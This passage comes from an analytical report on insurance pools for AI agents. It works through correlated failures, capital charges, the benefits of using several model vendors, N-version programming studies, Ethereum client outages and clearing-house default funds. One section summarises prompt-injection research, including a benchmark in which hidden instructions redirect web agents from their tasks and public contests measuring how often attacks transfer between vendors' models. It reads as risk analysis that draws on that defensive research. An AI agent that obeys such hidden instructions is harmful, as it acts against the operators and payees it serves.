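dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, make this argument for a draft rule that would extend correlation penalties to outages. When validators go offline together, the draft multiplies an existing penalty by up to 256, depending on how much more stake than usual is offline. If 10% of the stake failed together for a day, each affected validator would lose about three and a half weeks of rewards, compared with about one day's rewards for a validator that failed alone. The multiplier is highest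 at the start of an outage, so that small operators, who tend to take longer over repairs, don't pay much more than large ones.

The draft acknowledges that it would also penalize bystanders. A validator that happened to be offline for six hours during an unrelated failure, with 40% of the stake offline, would lose about three weeks of rewards. Ethereum can't identify which validators belong to the failing group, but a pool of agents with a reliable inventory of components could limit a correlation penalty to members that had the faulty one.

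For accidental failures, the Euler charge is a better answer to the objection than a penalty. The shared model costs an operator about $1,530 a year more than an isolated one because the operator must lock up more money. The operator knows this before choosing a model and pays it whether or not the update fails.

A pool could instead charge every member $30,000 and copy Ethereum's formula. If 300 of its 1,000 members failed, each of those 300 would lose 90% of its stake, or $27,000. Since this happens to a given member in only 0.3% of years, the expected cost is about $81 a year, which few operators would notice when choosing a model. *Supporting decentralized staking* similarly doubts that incentives which apply only in an exceptional attack are enough.

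The penalty would also raise too little to cover victims' claims. The 300 offenders would forfeit $8.1 million towards $30 million of claims, and the other members would have to supply the rest. Raising it all from the offenders would require $100,000 from each, the same as without a pool.

Rewarding unusual software also carries a risk, because rarely used models may have had less testing. Euler charges account for this only if the pool measures each model's failure rate. An isolated agent that failed in 2% of years would cost its operator about $2,110 a year in claims and locked money, compared with $2,580 for an agent on the shared model. Switching to the isolated agent would save the operator money as long as its failure rate stayed below about 2.4%.

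A pool can reasonably keep correlation penalties for deliberate breaches and for operators who ignore a published warning. The money from these penalties should go to victims, never to the other members. dapplion and colleagues reject distributing penalties to the validators that stay online, because an operator could then profit by causing a competitor's outage.

### Hidden dependencies

Euler charges give members on the shared model a reason to lie, because an operator that falsely declares its agent isolated saves about $1,530 a year. If 100 of the 500 members declared isolated actually used the shared model, the pool would hold $16.3 million but need $19.3 million. A typical shock would then produce 184 claims, and the pool could pay only 163 of them.

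The deterrence rule also applies to false declarations. If the pool has a 10% chance each year of discovering one, it must be able to take about $15,300 from the operator, but an operator that claims to be isolated has posted only $1,080. With a 50% chance of discovery, about $3,060 would be enough, and locking up that much costs an honest isolated member only about $100 a year more than its ordinary charge. Frequent audits are therefore better than rare audits with large penalties, as long as each audit costs little.

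Some operators will give wrong answers in good faith because a reseller has hidden its model or changed it without telling them. The pool can deal with both honest and deliberate errors by charging an agent as if it ran on the most common model until its operator proves otherwise. This gives operators a reason to demand that their suppliers disclose which model they use. Operators whose suppliers refuse will pay too much if their agents really are isolated, but the alternative is to let the other members bear an unknown risk.

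| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own logs | Which services the agent called and when | Entries the operator deleted or changed |
| Bills from the supplier | That the operator paid for a service, and roughly how much it used | The model behind a reseller's service |
| Usage records from the model's developer | Which model and version handled the requests | Use through another company's account |
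| Test questions with known wrong answers | Whether two services probably share a model | A reseller that sends tests and real work to different models |
| Reseller's signed statement | Who is liable if the statement is false | A false statement that nobody has discovered |

The developer's records are the strongest evidence of direct customers' usage. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model developers to track this usage. For a reseller's customers, the pool needs the reseller's permission to match requests at both ends, and privacy rules may limit what the pool can see. The developer often needs to share only the times and number of requests, not their text.

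Usage records also help with agents that divide their work between models. An operator may declare a rare model that handles one task in a hundred while the shared model does the rest. The pool should base the charge on the work that could cause a loss, because a model that approves payments matters more than one that only summarises emails.

Members could also inspect one another. Trout and colleagues describe how American nuclear operators created an institute after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants, and how good results earned lower premiums. Competing AI operators may prefer an independent auditor, who can confirm a dependency without revealing the rest of the system.

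This evidence can go out of date, because a reseller can change models the day after an audit. The pool should therefore require notice of any change, repeat its test questions at random times, and keep logs where the operator can't edit them. Trout and colleagues point out that without logs and details of a model's training data, claims staff can't trace an error to a fault in the underlying model. If an operator's logs are missing after a loss, the pool should still pay the victim, who had no control over the records, and then recover the money from the operator.

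## Testing whether several models or vendors restore pooling

A pool that charges more for using the most popular model pushes some of its members to other vendors. This restores much of the collateral saving lost when members shared a model, provided the vendors fail independently. If the vendors share a weakness, members may post far less collateral while remaining almost as exposed as before.

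### What four independent vendors would save

With all 1,000 agents on one model, covering the bad update in the running example requires about $30,000 of collateral per agent. Suppose the agents are instead split evenly among four vendors. Each vendor has a 1% yearly chance, independent of the others, of a bad update that makes 30% of its 250 agents fail. Each agent's overall chance of failing is still 1%.

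Shocks become smaller but more frequent. At least one vendor has a shock in 3.9% of years (1 − 0.99⁴). A shock at one vendor causes about 75 failures, and ordinary failures among the other 750 agents add about five. Two vendors have shocks in the same year only about 0.06% of the time. Since the fund may run out in 0.5% of years, it can run out in only about the worst ninth of years with a single shock. It therefore needs enough money to pay about 90 claims, or $9,000 per agent. If locked money costs 5% a year, the average member saves $1,050 a year.

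Two equal vendors would reduce the requirement to about $16,000, and ten would reduce it to about $5,000. An uneven split saves much less. If one vendor had 600 agents and the others had 200, 100 and 100, the pool would need about $18,300 per agent, because the largest vendor's shock is frequent enough to set the requirement by itself. A real pool is likely to be uneven, since three providers serve more than 80% of the deployments that Trout and colleagues describe.

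### A layer that all four vendors share

The four vendors may rent computers from the same cloud company, or members may reach all four through the same software package. Suppose that 0.6 percentage points of each vendor's 1% shock risk come from such a shared layer, and that a fault there makes 30% of all 1,000 agents fail at once. The other 0.4 points come from causes specific to each vendor. The requirement then goes back up to about $28,600 per agent, so using four vendors saves almost nothing.

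| Part of each vendor's 1% shock risk that comes from the shared layer | VaR per agent at 99.5% | ES per agent at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.2 points | $9,100 | $18,100 |
| 0.4 points | $9,400 | $26,200 |
| 0.6 points | $28,600 | $30,400 |
| All of it | $30,000 | $31,200 |

As with a single vendor, VaR jumps once the shared fault occurs in more than 0.5% of years, the share in which the fund is allowed to run out. At 0.4 points, the fund's size still depends on a bad year at one vendor, but at 0.6 points the fund has to pay about 286 claims.

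The pool with 0.4 points of shared risk meets its target with $9,400 per agent, but a shared fault would cause about 300 claims and the fund could pay only 94 of them. ES again reflects this danger, rising by about $4,000 for every 0.1 points of shared risk until the shared risk reaches 0.5 points. No pool can tell 0.4 from 0.6 points by counting past incidents, so a pool that gives a discount for using several vendors should base it on ES.

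### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and found that versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The same team later traced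 most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should be expected. Let the difficulty of an input be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with a chance equal to its difficulty squared. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over all inputs

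chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. A variance can't be negative, so they fail together more often than this unless every input is equally hard. In the earlier test with easy and hard questions, average difficulty was 30% and its variance was 4 percentage points, so two models both failed on 9% + 4%, or 13%, of the questions.

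The formula also works for a pool if years replace inputs. With one vendor, two agents both fail in about 0.095% of years. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of this. The other 0.085 come from the variance in that rate across years, because in some years every agent on the model is more likely to fail.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that two teams needn't find the same inputs hard. If teams use different methods, A and B, then

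chance that both fail = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if one method is good where the other is bad. Suppose method A fails on 10% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other half, and method B does the reverse. They then fail together on only 5% of the questions, less than the 9% that independence would give.

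Combining methods with different weaknesses is a more useful aim for a pool than having many vendors. Two language models from different companies may both accept a persuasive email requesting a change to a supplier's bank details. A simple program that compares the new details with a verified record would refuse the change, however well written the email was. It would also refuse some genuine changes, which a language model might handle correctly. Using both methods can therefore protect against losses that a second language model would not prevent.

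### Programs written by different vendors' agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial check of 200 cases and were then tested on the million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

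Changing the tool helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs (34 of 52), compared with 55% of those written with different tools (87 of 158). The main mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

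Redundancy still reduced failures. When the researchers took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, so voting removed isolated errors and had almost no effect on the shared mistake. None of the admitted programs written with Codex failed, so using only those would have worked better than mixing suppliers.

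The 200-case check missed the shared mistake because the inputs that trigger it are rare. In each programming language, two or more programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs, so 200 random cases have only about an 8% chance of including one of them. A pool that tests new members on a few hundred ordinary tasks would probably also miss a shared weakness this rare.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 problems and twelve models, so their results depend less on one specification. Majority voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the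 model.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The number of joint failures averaged about 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and about 3.4 on edge cases. How much a second vendor helps also depends on which vendor it is. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.8 on ordinary tests, while the most similar pair of weak models scored 2.4.

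Surprisingly, mixed groups of five were less reliable overall than groups from a single model, at 91% compared with 94%. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed three basic tests, so strong models probably supplied more of the single-model groups. Similarly, replacing a strong model in a pool with a weaker one may make failures less alike but more common.

Both studies used programming problems with known answers, and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly every model solved or failed. Both studies' percentages can't be converted directly into yearly losses, but they agree with the benchmark studies described earlier, in which changing vendors alone reduced shared errors only slightly.

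### Do attacks transfer between vendors?

An attacker looks for inputs that many models fail on, so the average overlap in their failures on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to the risk. That risk depends on how often an attack that works on one vendor's model also works on another's.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often hidden instructions that redirect one model from its task also redirect others. On tasks where an instruction hijacked GPT-5, it also hijacked the other models 82.5% of the time on average. The rate was 90% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 88.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Attacks transferred less often in the opposite direction, and many that worked on less robust models failed on GPT-5.

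Suppose the pool's 1,000 agents are split evenly among four vendors, and an attack developed against the most robust vendor makes 30% of that vendor's 250 agents cause a loss. If the attack also reaches the other 750 agents and transfers at the measured rate of 82.5%, it makes about 25% of them cause a loss. The total is about 261 claims, compared with 300 if all the agents used one model. An attack developed against the weakest vendor might not spread to the others, which would limit the total to 75 claims. But a patient attacker has good reason to start with the most robust vendor, so the pool can't count on the smaller loss.

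Two large public contests support the finding. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules. The researchers then tested the attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks transferred at high rates between models from the same developer, and those that beat robust models tended to beat weaker ones too. One attack, with small changes, worked in 45–58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. Selected attacks also succeeded against two models that had not been in the contest. The researchers concluded that different AI systems are at risk of correlated failures.

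*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on the more recent contest, in which 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks commonly transfer between models, but not always. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, but the researchers also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen and failed against every closed model.

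These rates probably overstate those a pool would see in an ordinary year, because contestants could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which an outsider usually can't. All three studies also tested models available in 2025, so a pool should repeat the measurement on the models its members use now.

### Weaknesses that a list of suppliers misses

Agents can fail alike without an attacker or a common supplier. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains that the study separates concentration from correlation. Concentration, like a single point of failure, is dependence on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they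 have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even if no provider has an outage.

An inventory can find concentration but may miss correlation. According to Cueto, correlation may become visible only as a pattern of claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at otherwise unrelated organisations. By then the pool is already paying claims. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) concludes that risk controls based only on the number of providers may overlook these connections.

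The study also sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The mildest zone holds limited, understandable losses that ordinary insurance can cover in principle, and the worst holds systemic losses whose scale and causes nobody can determine beforehand. Buying from more vendors could move a pool toward the milder zones, because a fault at one vendor would reach fewer members, but it could also move the pool toward the worse ones, because a fault common to all the vendors would be harder to trace.

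The study is weaker evidence than the experiments. It rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter notes that it doesn't measure how often AI systems fail together or what such failures cost. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the four zones are conceptual and have no probabilities attached. A pool can use the study to decide what to look for, but not to set the size of a discount.

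### Two failures on Ethereum

Ethereum uses diverse software on a live network. Several teams write separate programs, called clients, to the same specification, and validators choose which to run. Two incidents in 2025 show when this diversity helps.

In December 2025, a fault in the Prysm client overloaded the machines of many validators that used it. The share of validators casting votes fell to about 75%. Ethereum needs votes from two-thirds of the stake to finalise blocks, or make them practically irreversible, so it kept finalising them while Prysm's users recovered. Most validators ran other clients that did not have the fault. If a client with more than a third of the stake had failed in the same way, finalisation would have stopped.

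Several clients failed together in February 2025 on Holesky, a test network where developers were trying out an upgrade. Three major clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. They accepted a block that correctly configured clients rejected, and most validators followed them onto the wrong chain. Voting for the right chain afterwards could have exposed those validators to slashing, which made recovery harder. Holesky didn't finalise blocks again for about two weeks. Different teams had written the three clients in different languages, but this didn't protect against a mistake in a value that all three needed.

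For a pool of agents, the equivalent of Holesky's address might be a template of standing instructions that operators copy from one another, or a list of approved payees that every agent reads. An error in either would affect agents on all four vendors. A pool should therefore compare its members' settings as well as their software.

Even the Prysm case is less encouraging for a pool than for a network. Ethereum needed only enough healthy validators to keep running, and the validators that failed simply missed their rewards. A pool has to pay for every agent that causes a loss, however well the others are working, so diversity helps it only by reducing the number of claims.

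### When a second vendor makes things worse

So far each agent has used one vendor, and different agents have used different vendors. An operator might instead build one agent from several vendors' models, with one model reading documents, another planning, a third writing messages and a fourth making payments, for example. If a shock at any of the four can make the agent cause a loss, using several vendors has increased the risk.

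Suppose all 1,000 agents work this way and a shock at any vendor makes 30% of them fail. Shocks reach the whole pool in 3.9% of years instead of 1%. The collateral requirement rises to about $32,000 per agent, compared with $9,000 in the other four-vendor arrangement. The expected yearly cost of shocks rises from $300 to about $1,180 per agent.

Each extra vendor also brings another set of keys, another company that can suffer a breach and another route for harmful instructions. An operator can limit these risks by giving each vendor's model access only to what its part of the work requires. Unlike an extra component, a backup is needed only when the main model is unavailable, but its keys are usually valid all year, and a thief can use them while the backup is idle.

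### Weaker models

The most capable or most robust vendor is often the most popular, so moving members elsewhere can raise the ordinary failure rate. Going from one vendor to four independent ones saves $1,050 per agent per year in locked money. Each extra percentage point on the average failure rate costs $1,000 per agent per year in claims and about $50 in additional collateral. A rise in the average rate from 1% to 2% would therefore cancel the saving and add about ten victims a year.

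The differences between vendors can be larger than that. In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. If hidden instructions accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the yearly failure rate on the strongest model, and losses rose in proportion to attack success, they would account for 1.7 points on the weakest model doing the same work. The increase may be smaller, since many contest attacks would never reach a real agent, but the pool should measure the difference before it rewards members for switching vendors.

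### Backup vendors and overload

Backups are the best argument for having several vendors. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports an IBM survey in which business leaders had an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, mostly because of vendors' services. Eighty-one per cent said a seven-day outage at a vendor would cause severe or critical disruption. IBM sells technology for managing such problems, and a disruption is not necessarily a loss that a pool would cover. Even so, outages are evidently common enough for a backup to be worth having.

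Backup vendors can be overloaded because all of a failed vendor's customers switch to them at once. Suppose four vendors serve equal shares of the market and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails and its customers move evenly to the others, each remaining vendor's workload rises by a third, to 107% of its capacity. They could absorb the extra work only if they had been running at 75% or less. An overloaded vendor may slow down, limit each customer's requests or fail as well, so one outage can cause another.

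The load on backup vendors after a failure depends mostly on how many customers outside the pool switch to them, because even 1,000 agents are a small part of a large vendor's business. Even if the largest provider has only 26.7% of the market, the minimum calculated earlier, its failure would leave the others with 36% more work. A pool should give credit for a backup only if the operator has reserved capacity with the backup vendor, or if the agent can stop safely while it waits.

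### Whether diversity speeds up repairs

With several vendors, an attack on one can serve as a warning to the rest. If an attack appears on Monday and the other vendors block it by Wednesday, an attacker who needs a week to adapt it is too late. Vendors are more likely to block an attack in time if information about it is shared. The organisers of the 2026 contest gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models and gave the full set to British and American government institutes.

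Repairs can also take longer when there are more vendors. If each of four vendors has an independent 90% chance of fixing a flaw within a week, the chance that all four do so is only 66%. Members using the slowest vendor stay exposed after the others have fixed the flaw, when it is probably public. A pool can reduce this risk by moving those members' riskiest work to a repaired model or stopping it until their vendor fixes the flaw.

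Using several vendors does not help if an attack reaches all of them within the hour. At the measured 82.5% transfer rate, a fast attack would cause most of its damage before any vendor could react. Diversity therefore helps most against faults specific to one vendor, such as bad updates and outages, and against attacks that spread slowly.

### A test before granting a discount

The strictest rule is to add up the agents' separate capital charges without any reduction for pooling. Nagaraj and Lee argue for this rule when agents share a base model, on the grounds that their failure correlation is close to one. The rule is stricter than their own simulation or the running example would justify, because pooling still saved money in both when the agents shared a model. However, a similar rule is a sensible starting assumption for different vendors. The pool should treat all four vendors as one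 until tests show otherwise, and then lower the requirement only as far as the results justify.

The pool should carry out these checks itself or hire an independent tester, because operators' own statements aren't enough. In IBM's survey, 91% of leaders said they did not fully understand their organisation's dependencies across AI vendors, models and infrastructure.

| Check | How to carry it out | What counts against a discount |
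|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | Trace each vendor's model to its developer, cloud and connecting software, and compare members' instructions and settings | A part whose failure would reach several vendors' agents |
| Joint failures | Give agents on different vendors the same tasks, including rare and extreme ones | Nearly as many joint failures as between agents on one vendor |
| Attack transfer | Develop attacks on each vendor in turn and try them on the others | Frequent transfer in any direction |
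| Ordinary failures | Compare each vendor's failure rate on the members' own work | A rate high enough to cancel the saving |
| Switching | Cut off one vendor without warning, during a busy hour | Agents that stop unsafely, or a backup that can't take the load |

The pool can measure joint failures as Tieman and Markou do, by the chance that both agents are wrong when at least one is. They had each model answer every question five times, so that a single unlucky answer would not distort the result. The pool then compares this measure with the value expected if failures were independent. If two agents each fail on 20% of tasks, independence means both fail on 4% and at least one fails on 36%, so the expected value is about 11%. Suppose the measure is 50% for agents on the same vendor and 45% for agents on different vendors. Changing vendors then removes only about an eighth of the excess over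 11%, which would justify very little discount.

The choice of tasks matters more than their number. The test should concentrate on events that would reach many members at once, such as a market crash, a false price or a harmful page that many agents read. Edge cases should get extra weight because Nogueira and colleagues found the most overlap there.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about how often attacks transfer between vendors. If 20 attacks succeed against one vendor and none works on the others, the true transfer rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If 5 of the 20 work on the others, it could be as high as 46%. The pool should use these upper limits, calculated for the direction in which attacks transfer most easily.

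Cueto reports that Zurich also recommends testing whether a firm can switch to alternatives, override AI decisions and continue its most important work during a disruption. A real interruption shows better than a written plan whether the backup still works with the agent's current tools and instructions. A second exercise, in which the main model stays available but gives wrong answers, shows whether the operator notices.

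The test results are used to estimate how much of each vendor's risk is shared. Suppose each vendor's 1% consists of 0.6 points from its own updates, 0.3 points from attacks and 0.1 points from a cloud company that all four use. The cloud's 0.1 points are shared. If the tests can't rule out a 46% transfer rate for attacks, another 0.14 points count as shared, for a total of 0.24. The ES is then about $19,700 per agent, compared with $31,200 for a single vendor, so a discount of about 37% is reasonable. Without the tests, the pool would have to assume that all 0.3 points from attacks are shared, which would raise the total to 0.4 points and reduce the discount to 16%.

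The discount should end when the evidence no longer describes the pool. A new model version, a change of cloud company or a merger between vendors can suddenly create a shared weakness. Members can also create one by drifting back to the most popular vendor. After any of these changes, the pool should recalculate the ES at once and return to the single-vendor requirement for any group of members it hasn't retested within a fixed period, such as three months.

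## Limiting what the pool promises and finding outside cover

The pool in the last example needed almost $20,000 per agent, even with a tested discount for using four vendors. If members won't lock up that much, the pool must promise victims less or find someone else to pay. The table applies the main choices to the running example, in which all 1,000 agents use one model and a bad update causes $30 million of claims. For simplicity, it leaves out the seven or so unrelated claims expected in the same year.

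| Arrangement | Locked up per agent | Paid towards the $30 million | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collateral | $30,000 | $30 million | Nobody |
| Cap of $10 million per event | $10,000 | $10 million | Operators that can pay, otherwise victims |
| No cap, but a $10 million fund shared in proportion when it runs out | $10,000 | $10 million | Operators that can pay, otherwise victims |
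| Exclusion of upstream model failures | $1,500 | Nothing | Operators that can pay, otherwise victims |
| $10 million fund, then calls on members | $10,000 | Up to $30 million | Members, or victims if members can't pay |
| $10 million fund, then reinsurance | $10,000 | $30 million | The reinsurer |
| $10 million fund, then a state backstop | $10,000 | $30 million | Taxpayers, unless the state charges for it |

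### A cap on each event

An event cap limits the pool's total payout for losses from one cause. With a $10 million cap, the pool pays a third of each claim, so a victim who lost $100,000 receives $33,333. If the update had hit 60% of the agents, each victim would receive $16,667.

The cap saves each operator $1,000 per agent per year if locking up money costs 5% a year. The unpaid $20 million averages only $200 per agent per year, because the update has a 1% chance of happening each year. A customer might reasonably accept weaker cover in return for a lower fee. But some victims, such as a supplier whose payment an agent sent to a thief, are not customers and get nothing in return for the weaker cover.

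The operator may still owe the victim the other $66,667, depending on the contract and the law. It can try to recover the money from the model's vendor, but vendors' standard terms usually limit their liability to a year's fees. Vendors' own insurance is also limited. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

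The pool also needs a rule for dividing the $10 million. If it pays claims in the order they are filed, the first 100 victims are paid in full and the other 200 receive nothing. Proportional payment treats them equally, but the proportion depends on the total number of claims. The pool could pay 20% of each claim immediately, which it can afford for up to 500 claims, and the rest of each victim's share after a closing date for filing.

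An uncapped pool with only $10 million would also pay proportionally, but it would be insolvent, and victims of unrelated failures would have to share the same money. A capped pool can protect those victims by holding a little more than the cap.

### What counts as one event

An aggregation clause determines which losses a contract treats as one event. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. The insurance limit applied to each event, so two events meant twice the cover. Juries reached different answers for insurers that had used different wordings.

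Reinsurance contracts for storms often count all damage within 72 hours as one event. That rule works badly for a model fault that causes losses over weeks. Suppose an update makes agents pay forged invoices, the vendor withdraws it after 21 days, and the 300 claims arrive evenly over that time. A 72-hour rule divides them into seven events of about 43 claims each. Each event costs about $4.3 million, which is below the cap, so the pool owes the full $30 million.

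Defining the event by its cause avoids this problem but can group too many losses together. If all losses from one version of a model count as one event, a year of unrelated mistakes by that version may share a single $10 million. The contract also has to account for a second update that fixes only part of the fault. Trout and colleagues suggest stating directly what connects the losses, such as whether similar false outputs from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

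A workable clause might group losses that result from the same defect in the same component and begin within 90 days of the first loss. An engineer whom both sides accept in advance could decide doubtful cases. The pool could also limit its total payments for all shared causes to $12 million a year. Claimants would then gain at most $2 million by arguing that one fault was several events.

Even a carefully written clause may end up in court. CSIS describes how the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024.

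### Excluding failures of the model

A pool can also refuse to cover losses that originate in a vendor's model. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for insurers at present. In the running example, this exclusion would reduce collateral to $1,500 per agent, because the fund would cover only separate failures, but it would leave about 300 victims unpaid by the pool.

The exclusion is hard to apply because missing logs can make it impossible to trace a loss to the model. Suppose the contract requires the pool to prove that the model was at fault, and the pool does so for 180 of the 300 claims. It then owes $12 million on the other 120 and has only $1.5 million. If operators must instead prove that the model was not at fault, the pool is safer, but a victim may lose a valid claim because the operator kept poor records.

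A cap is usually the better choice for both sides. It limits what the pool can owe, and victims of a shared failure receive something without waiting for an investigation of the model.

### Calling on members afterwards

Members of a mutual can agree to pay more after a large loss. In the running example, a call of $20,000 per agent would raise the missing $20 million. Until then, members could use the money elsewhere, saving $1,000 per agent per year, the same amount as under the cap.

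However, the call comes just after the failures, and if the operators of the 300 failed agents can't pay, it raises only $14 million and victims receive 80% of what they are owed. Raising the full amount from the other 700 would take about $28,600 per agent. One operator with 200 agents would suddenly owe $5.7 million, and its own failure could create another shortfall.

To prevent a run, members have to remain liable for events that began before they left. The pool should also check each year that they could pay. If members have different dependencies, the pool should set their shares of a call using the same risk-based charges it uses for their collateral.

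### How clearing houses layer their money

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays if either side fails. Each trader posts margin, which is collateral based on that trader's positions, and members also contribute to a shared default fund. The clearing house uses the defaulter's own money first.

Nasdaq Clearing, in Sweden, had to use its shared fund in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) explains that the margin was designed to cover a change of up to about €4 in that gap. On 10 September the gap widened by €5.56. The previous daily record since 2011 was €1.60. Aas couldn't meet a demand for more margin, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

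Nasdaq invited four members to bid for his positions. According to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), the sale left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. The layers absorbed it in this order.

| Layer | Size | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral | Not published | All |
| Nasdaq's first layer of capital | €7 million | All |
| Other members' contributions to the commodities fund | €166 million | €107 million |
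| Nasdaq's second layer of capital | SEK 200 million (about €19 million) | None |
| Members' fund for all Nasdaq's clearing services | Not stated | None |
| Further guarantees from members | Not stated | None |

Nasdaq then required each remaining member to pay in about 68.2% of its most recently calculated contribution to rebuild the fund. It sent the notices on Thursday with a Monday deadline, and all the members paid. Reuters reported that any member that missed the deadline would itself be in default.

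The layers contained the loss, but most of it fell on firms that had no part in the trade. BIS says Nasdaq had given Aas a 50% discount on his margin because it expected the two electricity prices to keep moving together. Nasdaq also charged him nothing extra for holding a large share of a shrinking market. By contrast, when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, unwinding its $9 trillion portfolio of interest rate swaps in London used only about a third of the margin it had posted. Lehman's portfolio was much larger but more balanced, and the swaps were easier to trade.

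The Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later issued a warning to Nasdaq Clearing and fined it SEK 300 million for serious deficiencies, including an error in the margin calculation (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). In a clarification, Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not established that this error caused the 2018 losses.

Nasdaq could rebuild its fund because only one member had failed and the others could pay. Even so, *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports that many members' margins were too small around that time. International standards generally require a clearing house to withstand the default of its one or two largest members, but a pool of agents may have to withstand 300 failures at once.

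The pool can still copy the order of the layers. If each operator posted an extra $5,000 per agent, to be taken before any shared money, the deposits for the 300 failed agents would cover $1.5 million. That would improve deterrence but leave $28.5 million in losses for the other layers to cover.

Varma's *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* also recommends separate funds for different markets, so that a loss in one can't exhaust the others. A pool could have a separate fund for each popular model. This would protect members from a bad update to a model they don't use, but members using the affected model would still have only one another to rely on.

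### Shipowners' clubs and nuclear operators

The Protection and Indemnity Clubs arose after a British law exposed shipowners to new liabilities that insurers didn't want to cover. Afroze reports that twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance that extends cover to $3.1 billion. Beyond that, they have agreed to support one another up to about $9 billion. Members must meet standards for safety and crew training to stay insured.

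These arrangements absorb one enormous loss well, because a collision involves only a few ships and leaves the rest able to contribute. They work less well when one cause threatens many ships. CSIS notes that insurers withdrew liability cover for war risks in the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran.

American nuclear operators also depend on many healthy members paying for one that fails. The law requires ordinary insurance to pay first, and then the whole industry contributes. Together, these two sources provide the roughly $13 billion described earlier, or around $130 million for each of about a hundred reactors. CSIS argues that the scheme works partly because there are few reactors, everyone knows where they are, and one federal agency oversees them. A fault in an AI model could instead cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common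 regulator.

| Feature | Ships | Nuclear plants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large loss | One ship or collision | One plant | One fault affecting many members |
| Members still able to pay | Almost all | Almost all | Perhaps 70% in the running example |
| Inspection | Ships and crews | Plants and their staff | Possible, but a model can change the next day |

Agents share the third feature to some extent, since a pool can require its members to be tested. They lack the first two, which the older arrangements rely on most.

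A mutual of model developers would be closer to the nuclear scheme, because a bad update would then be one member's failure. Trout and colleagues suggest such a mutual for catastrophic risks, partly because its members could fund safety research and check one another. But with three companies supplying most of the market, a failure at one would leave few others to pay.

### What reinsurers would have to cover

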